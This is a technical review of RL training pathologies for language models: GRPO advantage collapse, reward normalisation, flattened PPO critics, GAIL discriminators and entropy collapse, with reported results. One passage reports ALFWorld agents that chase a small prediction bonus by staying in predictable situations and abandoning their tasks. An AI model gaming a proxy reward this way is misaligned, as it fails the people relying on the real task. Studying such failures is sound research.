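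If all eight answers are correct, the numerator is 1 − 1 = 0 for each, and if all eight are wrong, it is 0 − 0 = 0. The group then adds nothing to the update, even though the checker judged every answer correctly. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this advantage collapse.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p and its answers are independent, a group of eight is unanimous with probability

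p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that all eight answers in a group receive the same correct-or-incorrect reward is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.98 or 0.02. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight have identical rewards once p falls below 8.3%. By symmetry, the same is true above 91.7%. The lower threshold falls slowly as groups get larger, to 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32.

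All the answers in a group can receive the same reward by chance, even when the reward varies across the model's answers. At p = 0.9, the reward variance is 0.09, more than a third of its maximum of 0.25, so the policy still has something to learn, but 43% of groups of eight show no difference in reward. Sampling more answers can reveal the difference unless p is 0 or 1.

### How often groups are unanimous

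The Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) of He and colleagues is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold. Under GRPO, it averaged between 28% and 45% for six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest model had the highest rate. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found zero-variance groups in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77%), using groups of eight answers to competition mathematics problems. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

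The rise makes sense if the model starts to get some prompts right every time, just as it earlier got some wrong every time. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) counts only all-wrong groups, whose share was nearly 45% even with 16 answers per group and fell to about 35%. *What Broke & Why* likewise reports from practice that the range of prompts that still provide a training signal shrinks as the model improves. A loss of entropy also produces groups with identical scores, because a policy that keeps giving the same answer keeps getting the same score.

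He and colleagues trained on 500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved 30% to 50% of the time. At those success rates, the formula gives at most 6% unanimous groups, but the average for that model was 40%. Either success rates moved toward 0% or 100% soon after training began, or the initial difficulty estimates did not match the conditions of training.

Across 245 training set-ups, the ACR over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy. A high early ACR is therefore a useful warning of low final accuracy, and measuring it takes no extra computation. But the set-ups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which could affect accuracy in other ways, so the correlation does not show how much the unanimous groups reduced accuracy.

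A group of answers that all receive the same reward can still change the policy if training includes a penalty for diverging from the reference model. This penalty is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. To isolate the effect, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a model had answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none. When the model trained on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

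In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act over several turns, sorting prompts into six buckets by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew with reward variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stayed the same and so dominated where rewards hardly differed. They argue that this leads to "template collapse", in which the model's reasoning still varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the prompt. Entropy does not reveal this collapse. A measure of how well the prompt can be identified from the reasoning had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, whereas the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

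### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 or 0.01 leaves the advantages unchanged as long as the standard deviation stays well above ε. In principle this helps when an accurate reward model gives scores that lie close together, but it also enlarges meaningless differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both. In the paper's tests, subtracting the mean without dividing made the reward rise faster and peak higher.

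The division does harm when noise is large relative to the real differences between rewards, because it amplifies the noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which treats each reward as true quality plus noise, reports that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, traces unstable training on tightly clustered rewards to a very small denominator.

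The worst case is a group in which every attempt fails and only a minor bonus differs. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with 10 points for success and none for failure. A small bonus rewarded the agent for predicting what it would observe next. Its design kept the total bonus for an attempt to at most λ = 0.1, so it looked harmless. Write the bonus of attempt i as λsᵢ. If all attempts fail and nothing else differs much, the advantage is

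λ(sᵢ − mean(s)) / (λ std(s) + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s).

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so a bonus of a hundredth of a point changes the policy as much as one of a hundred points. In Wang's runs, varying λ over a tenfold range made no difference, and the success rate ended at 1% or less each time. With no signal from the task reward, the agents followed the bonus. They learned to predict their observations almost perfectly by staying in predictable situations, and stopped completing tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to its level in training without the bonus.

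Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this, but it leaves the advantages in a truly unanimous group at zero.

### Dropping groups and choosing problems

*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, requires each group to contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. It discards groups that don't and samples new prompts until the batch is full. He et al. compared this with discarding the groups without refilling the batch, and with their own method, AVSPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps with each method and measured accuracy on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

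| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.3% | 65.0% | 1.0× |
| Drop unanimous groups | 66.2% | 67.1% | 1.0× |
| DAPO: drop and resample | 65.8% | 68.3% | 1.8× |
| AVSPO: virtual rewards | 69.7% | 74.1% | 1.0× |

Simply dropping groups whose answers all received the same reward could not have helped much. These runs had no KL penalty, so such groups contributed nothing to the update, and leaving them out mainly makes the average over the remaining groups larger, which is close to raising the learning rate. Dropping matters more when a penalty is active. Wang, Gui and colleagues ranked prompts by reward variance and kept the top ones until these accounted for a set fraction of the batch's total variance. This improved performance and made the reasoning depend more on the prompt.

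Resampling supplies groups whose rewards differ, but it requires generating more answers. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that resampling raised the training objective but not accuracy. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO treats hard problems as worthless. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight answers in a group are wrong 85% of the time, and DAPO discards the group. Training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty and neglects those at the edge of the model's ability. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of samples by prompt, so that hard prompts are more likely to produce a correct answer.

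Another approach is to pick suitable problems before sampling. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so it is highest at p = 0.5. Aphale and Liu kept only coding problems that a reference model had solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts. But a fixed list goes out of date as the model changes. In one of their runs, the success rate on test problems fell from 8.5% to 2% within 150 steps, and most groups become unanimous once the rate drops slightly below 8.5%. *LEEPS* (2026) therefore keeps choosing prompts during training. It favours those likely to give mixed groups and explores those whose success rates are poorly known, without generating extra answers to choose them.

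### Virtual rewards

AVSPO (Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization) keeps unanimous groups but changes their statistics. When the ACR exceeds a moving threshold, it adds K virtual rewards to each unanimous group before computing the mean and standard deviation, where K is G√ACR, rounded up. The virtual rewards have no text attached, and only the real answers enter the update. They are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 in an all-correct group, and up to 0.1 in an all-wrong group.

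With a group of eight answers and an ACR of 0.55, K = 6, so six virtual rewards are added. If all eight answers are correct, the virtual rewards are 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 1/7. The mean drops to 0.79, the standard deviation becomes 0.29, and every real answer gets an advantage of +0.73. If all eight are wrong, every real answer gets −0.73. The ceiling of 0.1 does not affect these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, as it cancelled Wang's λ.

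AVSPO raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks by 3.7 to 6.1 points compared with GRPO, depending on the model. Most of these results come from single runs, though He and colleagues repeated some with five random seeds. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO scored 58.6% on MATH. Adding virtual rewards only to groups whose answers were all correct raised this to 60.8%, adding them only to groups whose answers were all wrong raised it to 63.2%, and adding them to both raised it to 67.2%.

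However, the comparison with GRPO overstates the benefit of AVSPO. On GSM8K, all six models scored lower after GRPO than before training, and five of the six scored lower after AVSPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 86.3% to 65.3% with GRPO and to 69.7% with AVSPO. Part of AVSPO's advantage may therefore be that it did less damage than GRPO in a training set-up that harmed the models.

The restored gradient can't show which of the eight answers was better, since all of them get the same advantage. It still depends on whether all were right or all were wrong, information that GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Subtracting a fixed 0.5 from each reward instead would preserve this information without virtual rewards.

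He and colleagues prove that the update from an all-wrong group also points in the right direction on average, lowering log(1 − p), the log-probability of failing. In the model with p = σ(s), the average push on s is 0.73p, which is 0.07 for a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.0007 for one that it solves 0.1% of the time. This average push is weakest on the problems where all-wrong groups are most common. Each update still makes the eight sampled answers less likely, and the probability they lose can go to other wrong answers.

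He and colleagues credit the even spacing of the virtual rewards for part of the gain, since setting them all to one half reached only 63.5% on MATH. But with K = 6, that change only raises the shared advantage in an all-correct group from 0.73 to 0.87. The difference in accuracy can therefore only come from step size or chance, not from more diverse rewards.

Two related methods add virtual rewards to every group. *NGRPO* (2025) adds a single maximum reward, so every answer in an all-wrong group gets the same negative advantage. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards of 0 and 1 when training agents that operate phone screens. Without these additions, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48% during training. The additions alone raised success on screens with missing or misleading information from 78.3%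 to 79.3% but lowered it on ordinary screens from 64.4% to 63.8%. Combining them with a rescaling that depends on the spread of the group's rewards raised success to 80.2% on the first kind of screen and 65.6% on the second.

Other methods use the model's own probabilities to distinguish between answers in a unanimous group. *Don't Waste Mistakes* penalises a wrong answer more if the model was confident in it, and RL-ZVP sets the size of each token's advantage by its entropy. Because these differences come from the model rather than the checker, they help only to the extent that confidence or entropy tracks the quality of the reasoning. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested RL-ZVP on two small models and found gains of only 0.1 to 0.3 points over GRPO. When *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on groups with zero advantage, a token-level signal designed to track correctness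 beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average.

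## Critics that predict nearly the same value everywhere

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so in a failed solution a correct first step is penalized as much as the mistake. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that is still common, can give the two different advantages. It trains a second model, the critic, to predict the expected final reward from each partly finished answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this expected reward, called the value, is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from that point.

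### From values to advantages

PPO samples answers, computes an advantage for each token and changes the token's probability accordingly. It also clips the ratio of new to old probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that one batch cannot move the policy far. Write Vₜ for the critic's prediction just before token t, and R for the reward at the end. Each token has an error term δₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ, except the last, where R takes the place of Vₜ₊₁. The advantage is

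Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves Aₜ = R − Vₜ.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the start of an answer. The first step raises it to 0.9, the second contains an error that cuts it to 0.1, and the third ends in a wrong result. With exact predictions and λ = 1, the steps get advantages of −0.5, −0.9 and −0.1, so the step with the error gets the largest penalty. If the critic predicts 0.5 throughout, all three get −0.5. With λ = 1, a critic that always predicts c gives every token an advantage of R − c.

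Training still runs with such a critic. At any point in the answer, a wrong prediction shifts the advantages of all possible next tokens by the same amount b, and this shift contributes

Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b ∇Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

to the expected gradient. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, note that a poor critic therefore leaves the gradient correct on average but can make it noisier.

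This holds for λ = 1. With a smaller λ, a constant critic makes every error term zero except the last, so Aₜ = λⁿ(R − c) for a token n places before the end. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places from the end gets 0.6% of the last token's advantage, so a constant critic removes most of the learning signal from the early part of a long answer.

### Value Flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found nearly flat predictions in practice and named the problem Value Flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with λ = 1. To estimate the true values, they cut off 64 answers at 19 points each and used the policy to complete them 128 to 256 times from every point. The share of successful completions often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. This happened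 in both correct and incorrect answers, and throughout training.

As training went on, the critic's average prediction for an answer became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but a shrinking share of the variance in its predictions came from differences between steps of the same answer. The collapse is therefore within answers, so a critic can predict nearly the same value at every step of one answer and still give easy and hard problems very different values.

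*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same authors, tested only whether the critic's predictions moved in the right direction. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the PPO critic's predictions did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had a single solution lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

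Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, can be high even when the critic's predictions don't change within a problem. It is defined as 1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant. Suppose a policy solves half its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 at every token of the first group and 0.05 at every token of the second has an explained variance of 0.81, but it gives no information about individual steps. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result. Its critics had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, but for most of training the largest model's critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

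Li and colleagues also reproduced the flattening in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid with holes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. As they enlarged the grid, the critic's predictions varied less from one cell to the next and became less accurate. They kept the training configuration fixed, so the critic probably saw each cell less often in the larger grids. The experiment shows that flattening also occurs outside language models, but not whether the larger grid itself or a shortage of data caused it.

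### Is a flat critic optimal?

Part of Li and colleagues' explanation concerns the critic's loss. Because the reward comes only at the end, the critic's target is the same R at every token. For an answer with T tokens and an average prediction V̄, the squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ(Vₜ − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(Vₜ − V̄)².

The first part is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalises any variation between steps, even correct variation.

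Wang and colleagues derive that, averaged over all the answers a policy could give, squared error at each point is lowest when the critic predicts the true value, which is the mean reward from that point on. A flat critic is therefore not necessarily the best one. In a two-step task, for example, the start could have a value of 0.5, and the first step could lead with equal probability to a state with value 1 or 0.

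| Critic | Predictions in a successful answer | Predictions in a failed answer | Error of the average | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True value | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The true critic is subject to the variance penalty, but its average prediction is so much closer to the outcome that its total error is half that of the flat critic. A critic that predicted 0.75 throughout successful answers and 0.25 throughout failed ones would have an even lower error, 0.0625. No critic can do this on new answers, because successful and failed answers begin in the same state.

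The flattening must therefore come from finite data, from the critic's internal features or from the optimiser. With finite data, a long partial answer usually occurs only once in training. A network that memorised the data could then predict each answer's final reward, 1 or 0, from early in the answer onward, and these flat predictions would have the lowest training loss. PPO limits such memorisation by discarding answers after a few updates. Kazemnejad and colleagues still suspect some memorisation, because their critic's error grew toward the later steps of an answer, which are more varied.

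Li and colleagues found more direct evidence in the critic's features. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, and the critic's internal states and gradients were very similar at nearby positions, though the gradients became less similar with distance. The critic's last layer multiplies an internal state by a list of weights, so the effect on learning there is easy to calculate. Suppose two positions have internal states h + d and h − d, with d at right angles to h. Gradient descent then learns the average of their two values at a rate proportional to ‖h‖² and the difference at a rate proportional to ‖d‖². If d is a tenth as long as h, the difference takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Reward models have the same weakness when answers are nearly identical. The problem is closer to a lost signal than to a zero at the optimum, because a better critic exists but the part of the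 gradient that leads to it is tiny.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, propose another cause, which is that a network cannot always judge a half-finished solution in a single pass. They froze a policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, ten times for each size. The errors were about the same at every size and varied sharply with the random seed. Their own critic, which reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10, improved more reliably with size. The sensitivity to random seeds, however, suggests that optimisation also contributes.

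Two other projects improved their critics by changing only the training. *T1* (2026) reports that raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance from −39, far worse than predicting a constant, to +0.11. *EasyPPO* (2026) normalises the critic's regression for noise, which made its gradients more stable and improved explained variance. Explained variance reveals little about individual steps, so neither result shows that the optimiser causes flattening.

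Wang and colleagues' method, TPPO, is a better test of the shared target. Its critic outputs one number per token and sums them to get the log-odds of success, so each number represents a change in those log-odds. The target at every token is still the final outcome. With the policy held fixed, this critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. When the policy and critic trained together, the advantage over PPO grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 percentage points. A critic can therefore improve despite the shared target, though even this one gets the direction of many changes wrong.

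### Training on a few separated positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O (Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization), does not change the policy's objective. It applies the critic's loss only at the positions 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and PPO uses all of these predictions to compute advantages.

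The squared error against the repeated continuations was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than with ordinary PPO at the three positions. The critic trained on those positions, so the figures are weak evidence about the rest of the answer, but the whole profile also fitted better in the six example problems that Li and colleagues plot. The internal states also became more varied. Their effective rank, an entropy-based count of the directions they occupy within an answer, rose from a median of 4.33 to 5.63.

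The policies improved as well. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven mathematics tests and six tests of general reasoning.

| Model and tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, general | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, general | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

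The larger model gained much less over PPO, and its scores fell on two tests, from 48.8% to 47.4% on Minerva (mathematics) and from 93.8% to 93.1% on ARC-C (science questions).

Further runs with the smaller model help separate the possible causes. Training on 16 or 64 positions gave rewards close to those of ordinary PPO, while training on 3, 4 or 8 gave higher rewards. But three positions chosen at random gave an accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below PPO's 37.6%. If the random positions change from answer to answer, they give the same gradient on average as the full loss with each answer weighted equally, so the result should be similar to PPO's.

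Using fewer positions also does little to weaken the variance penalty. For values that rise steadily from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.083 over the whole answer and 0.06 over the three chosen positions. So the benefit must come mostly from where the positions are, which fits the similar-gradients explanation better than the penalty explanation. Neither explanation predicts how much the end of the answer matters. Without the extra position at 95%, accuracy was 44.1%, and the output's repetition rate was 18.3% instead of 1.1%.

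### Pretraining, repeated continuations or no critic

The older remedy in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different error, which arises when critics start as copies of a reward model, a common practice. Reward models learn to score finished answers and tend to score unfinished ones lower, so these critics' predictions rose along every answer regardless of its quality. Each rise counted as a positive advantage, and the rises added up most for the earliest tokens. The policy learned to write shorter answers, and its accuracy fell. A constant critic would have avoided this bias because its predictions don't change from token to token, so when λ is below 1, a critic whose predictions rise regardless of quality can do more harm than a constant one.

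Yuan and colleagues pretrain the critic on a fixed policy's answers before training the policy. They use λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the final reward reaches early tokens undiminished, and a smaller λ for the policy. Their method, VC-PPO, scored 41.9% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 5.6% for PPO and 35.8% for GRPO. During pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic matches the range of the rewards in the fast stage, which even a constant prediction can partly do, and learns which tokens help in the slow stage. Stopping pretraining after 50 steps instead of 100 lowered accuracy early in policy training from 30.1% to 20.6%.

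*VAPO* (2025) adds several other changes and scored 60 on AIME, against 50 for DAPO. It scored 11 without pretraining and 33 without the separate values of λ. The benefit of pretraining the critic seems to depend on how bad the critic is at the start. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports no gain from a warm-up when training a small model on 1,460 problems. Li and colleagues' PPO critic came to predict nearly the same value everywhere even though it had trained alone for 20 batches first. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 32.0% with VAPO, 34.6% with PPO and 41.6% with TPPO. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.6%, 37.5% and 45.9%, respectively.

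VinePPO doesn't use a trained critic. At the start of each reasoning step, it has the policy finish the answer nine times and uses the average reward as the value. The estimates share no features, so nothing pulls them toward a common value. They are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 where the true value is 0.5. Even so, in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, 70% to 90% of them were within 0.05 of the true value, compared with 65% at best for PPO's critic. This accuracy is possible because many steps have values near 0 or 1, where the noise is small.

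Each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as a round of PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times sooner with the larger model and 3 times sooner with the smaller one, because it needed far fewer rounds. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that the computation required grows with both the number of continuations and the number of points evaluated, which is a serious obstacle for long answers.

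GRPO, which has no critic, finished within two points of PPO on mathematics in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also tested SPPO, which by design uses one predicted success rate for all the tokens of an answer. It averaged 35.6% and 38.0%, slightly more than PPO, which makes a separate prediction for each token. In these runs, PPO's token-level predictions brought no visible benefit, as one would expect if they were nearly the same for every token.

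Even a flat critic can supply a signal when all the answers in a group score the same. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore mix the group's average with the critic's prediction, giving the critic more weight when it predicts rewards well. They also let the critic see information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer. This helped most in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. A constant critic has an explained variance of exactly zero, so it falls on the boundary, but a critic that distinguishes only between problems easily passes this test.

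### Discriminators that output one half

In imitation learning, a constant prediction can be the sign of success. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes it, trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell an expert's actions from the policy's, and rewards the policy for confusing it. Let D be the discriminator's probability that an action in a given state came from the expert. With equal amounts of data from both, the best D is

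d_expert / (d_expert + d_policy),

where d is again the occupancy. If the policy matches the expert exactly, this is one half everywhere. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that GAIL's discriminator therefore no longer provides a useful reward function once training has fully succeeded.

Before that point, a discriminator can do better than outputting one half everywhere. If the expert picks action a 90% of the time and the policy picks it 50% of the time, the best discriminator outputs 0.64 for a and 0.17 for b, with a loss of 1.18, compared with 1.39 for constant outputs of one half. A discriminator that outputs one half here has failed, perhaps because it is too small or lacks the features that separate the expert from the policy. Its outputs look the same as in the successful case, but a stronger classifier trained on fresh samples would tell the two apart.

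The resulting constant reward can also change behaviour when episodes differ in length. With the common reward −log(1 − D), each step gets a reward of 0.69, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that agents with positive rewards may loop instead of finishing the task. With log D, each step gets a reward of −0.69, which favours ending the episode early. *Mature GAIL* (2019) shifts the reward so that it is zero when the discriminator outputs one half. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* adds that a constant reward can outperform the learned ones in some environments, so a high score for the policy is not evidence that its discriminator learned anything.

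## Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning with verified rewards

A policy can lose its variety even if the reward separates good answers from bad ones and the advantages are accurate. In many runs that train models on automatically checked answers in mathematics and code, the policy's entropy drops steeply early in training and then stays close to zero. Researchers calculate this entropy by averaging the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution over all positions in its answers.

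### Why rewarding correct answers concentrates a policy

The expected reward is the average of the answers' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. This average cannot exceed the largest reward, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer is optimal. If a problem has several correct answers, any policy that divides all its probability among them is also optimal.

Take the policy with two answers again, and let p be the probability of the right one. At p = 0.5 its entropy is log 2, or 0.693. At p = 0.9 it is

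0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325,

and at p = 0.99 it is 0.056. The effective number of answers falls from 2 to 1.38 and then to 1.06. With only one right answer, this loss of entropy is simply what learning looks like.

When several answers are right, the ordinary policy gradient also favours some of them over others. Suppose each answer *a* has an adjustable score z_a and a probability π_a proportional to *e* raised to z_a. The slope of the expected reward with respect to z_a is π_a A_a, where the advantage A_a is the answer's reward minus the average reward. If two right answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.2, both right answers have an advantage of 0.2, but their slopes are 0.10 and 0.06. The more probable answer's score therefore rises faster, although both are equally good, and the gap between them grows until the wrong answer is gone.

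Entropy collapse comes from the update rule, not the reward. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that, when there is a penalty for leaving the current policy, the best update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor. That update would keep the proportions among the right answers constant.

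Sampling noise changes the probabilities of correct answers. Suppose two correct answers each have probability 0.5, and noise is equally likely to shift the split to 60–40 in either direction. Each answer's average probability stays at 0.5, but the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673. Huang and colleagues prove that such losses accumulate on average, provided the entropy is concave along the update steps. They tested this by training a model on its own samples, first with a reward of 1 for every answer and then with a reward of −1. Entropy fell in both cases, even though a uniform penalty applies most often to the most common answers and might be expected to spread the policy out.

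A zero-entropy policy is therefore one of the optimal solutions, and the policy drifts toward it as it loses variety among right answers. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proves that the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy, so the training signal vanishes as entropy approaches zero, and a collapsed policy can hardly learn anything new.

### Entropy change as a covariance

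Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out when an update lowers entropy. For a policy with adjustable scores, the slope of the entropy H with respect to z_a is −π_a(log π_a + H). The average of log π is −H, so the bracket is the amount by which an answer's log-probability exceeds the average. If an update changes the scores by small amounts Δz_a, then

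ΔH ≈ −Σ π_a (log π_a + H) Δz_a = −Cov(log π, Δz).

The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the π_a in the slope, changes each score by ηA_a, where η is the step size. This gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A).

For the ordinary gradient, πA replaces A. In both cases, entropy falls when the answers that are already likely also have high advantages.

For the two-answer policy, the covariance with A is p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)). It is 0.198 at p = 0.9, zero at p = 0.5 and −0.198 at p = 0.1. A policy that learns an unlikely right answer therefore gains entropy until p reaches one half and loses it after that. Language models mostly start in the range where entropy falls, because pretraining has already made good tokens likely. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

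Later measurements support the derivation. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared the covariance formula with the actual change in entropy across 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction correctly in 42 of them (95.5%), and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

### The link between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula to their runs,

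R = −a eᴴ + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems and a and b are fitted constants. Accuracy cannot exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy. The runs in *The Entropy Mechanism* covered eleven models from four families, without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and accuracy had made 76% of its eventual gain. The formula reproduces this pair of numbers for a policy that starts at an entropy of 0.3 and ends at zero.

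Cui and colleagues concluded that a policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when no entropy is left. Later work has challenged this interpretation more than the fit itself. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept a model's entropy near its starting value. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition still rose, and ended higher than without the intervention. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) likewise gives a theoretical argument that an algorithm can maintain entropy while rewards rise, if it learns only from selected advantages.

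Huang and colleagues offer a reason why the two quantities move together. If a policy is right with probability ρ, the entropy of its whole answers is

H = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋,

where H₊ and H₋ are the entropies among right and wrong answers, and h(ρ), the entropy of being right or wrong, is at most 0.69. In their measurements, H₋ was usually several times H₊. Suppose that H₊ is 20 and H₋ is 80. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then cuts the entropy from about 63 to about 33, even if the policy keeps all its variety among right answers and among wrong ones. Part of the entropy that a policy "spends" is just the disappearance of mistakes, which are more varied than correct solutions.

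### Entropy bonuses and floors

The oldest remedy adds β times the entropy to the objective, which moves the optimum away from zero entropy. If the answer is a single token, and the reward r is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to *e* raised to r/β. With two possible tokens and β = 0.1, the right one gets 99.995%. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it gets only 13%, because the many unlikely wrong tokens add up to the rest. At β = 0.05 it is back to 99.97%, so the useful range of β is narrow.

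*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* reports weak or no gains from an ordinary entropy bonus. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a bonus with β = 0.01 in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. It prevented collapse at first, but after about 400 steps the entropy surged and the answers became long and unconstrained.

An adaptive floor applies the entropy bonus only when entropy is below a threshold. The bonus's coefficient rises by a fixed amount at each step below the threshold and falls by the same amount at each step above it. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at the model's entropy before training. Entropy first fell sharply, then climbed back and fluctuated around the threshold. Average accuracy on mathematics was almost the same as with GRPO, at 45.4% compared with 45.0%. Pass@64, the share of problems that at least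 one of 64 sampled answers solves, rose from 71.3% to 73.8%.

### Clipping limits and rounding

PPO and GRPO usually limit the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to at most 1.2. This barely constrains a token with probability 0.9, which can't exceed 1 anyway, but it keeps a token with probability 0.01 from rising above 0.012. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8.

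*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the clipping limits by training with random rewards. Such rewards contain nothing to learn, so without clipping the expected first-order change in entropy is zero. With both limits at their usual values, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The paper's proof assumes that one token has nearly all the probability, which is common in language models. A freshly initialised network, whose probabilities are almost uniform, kept its entropy.

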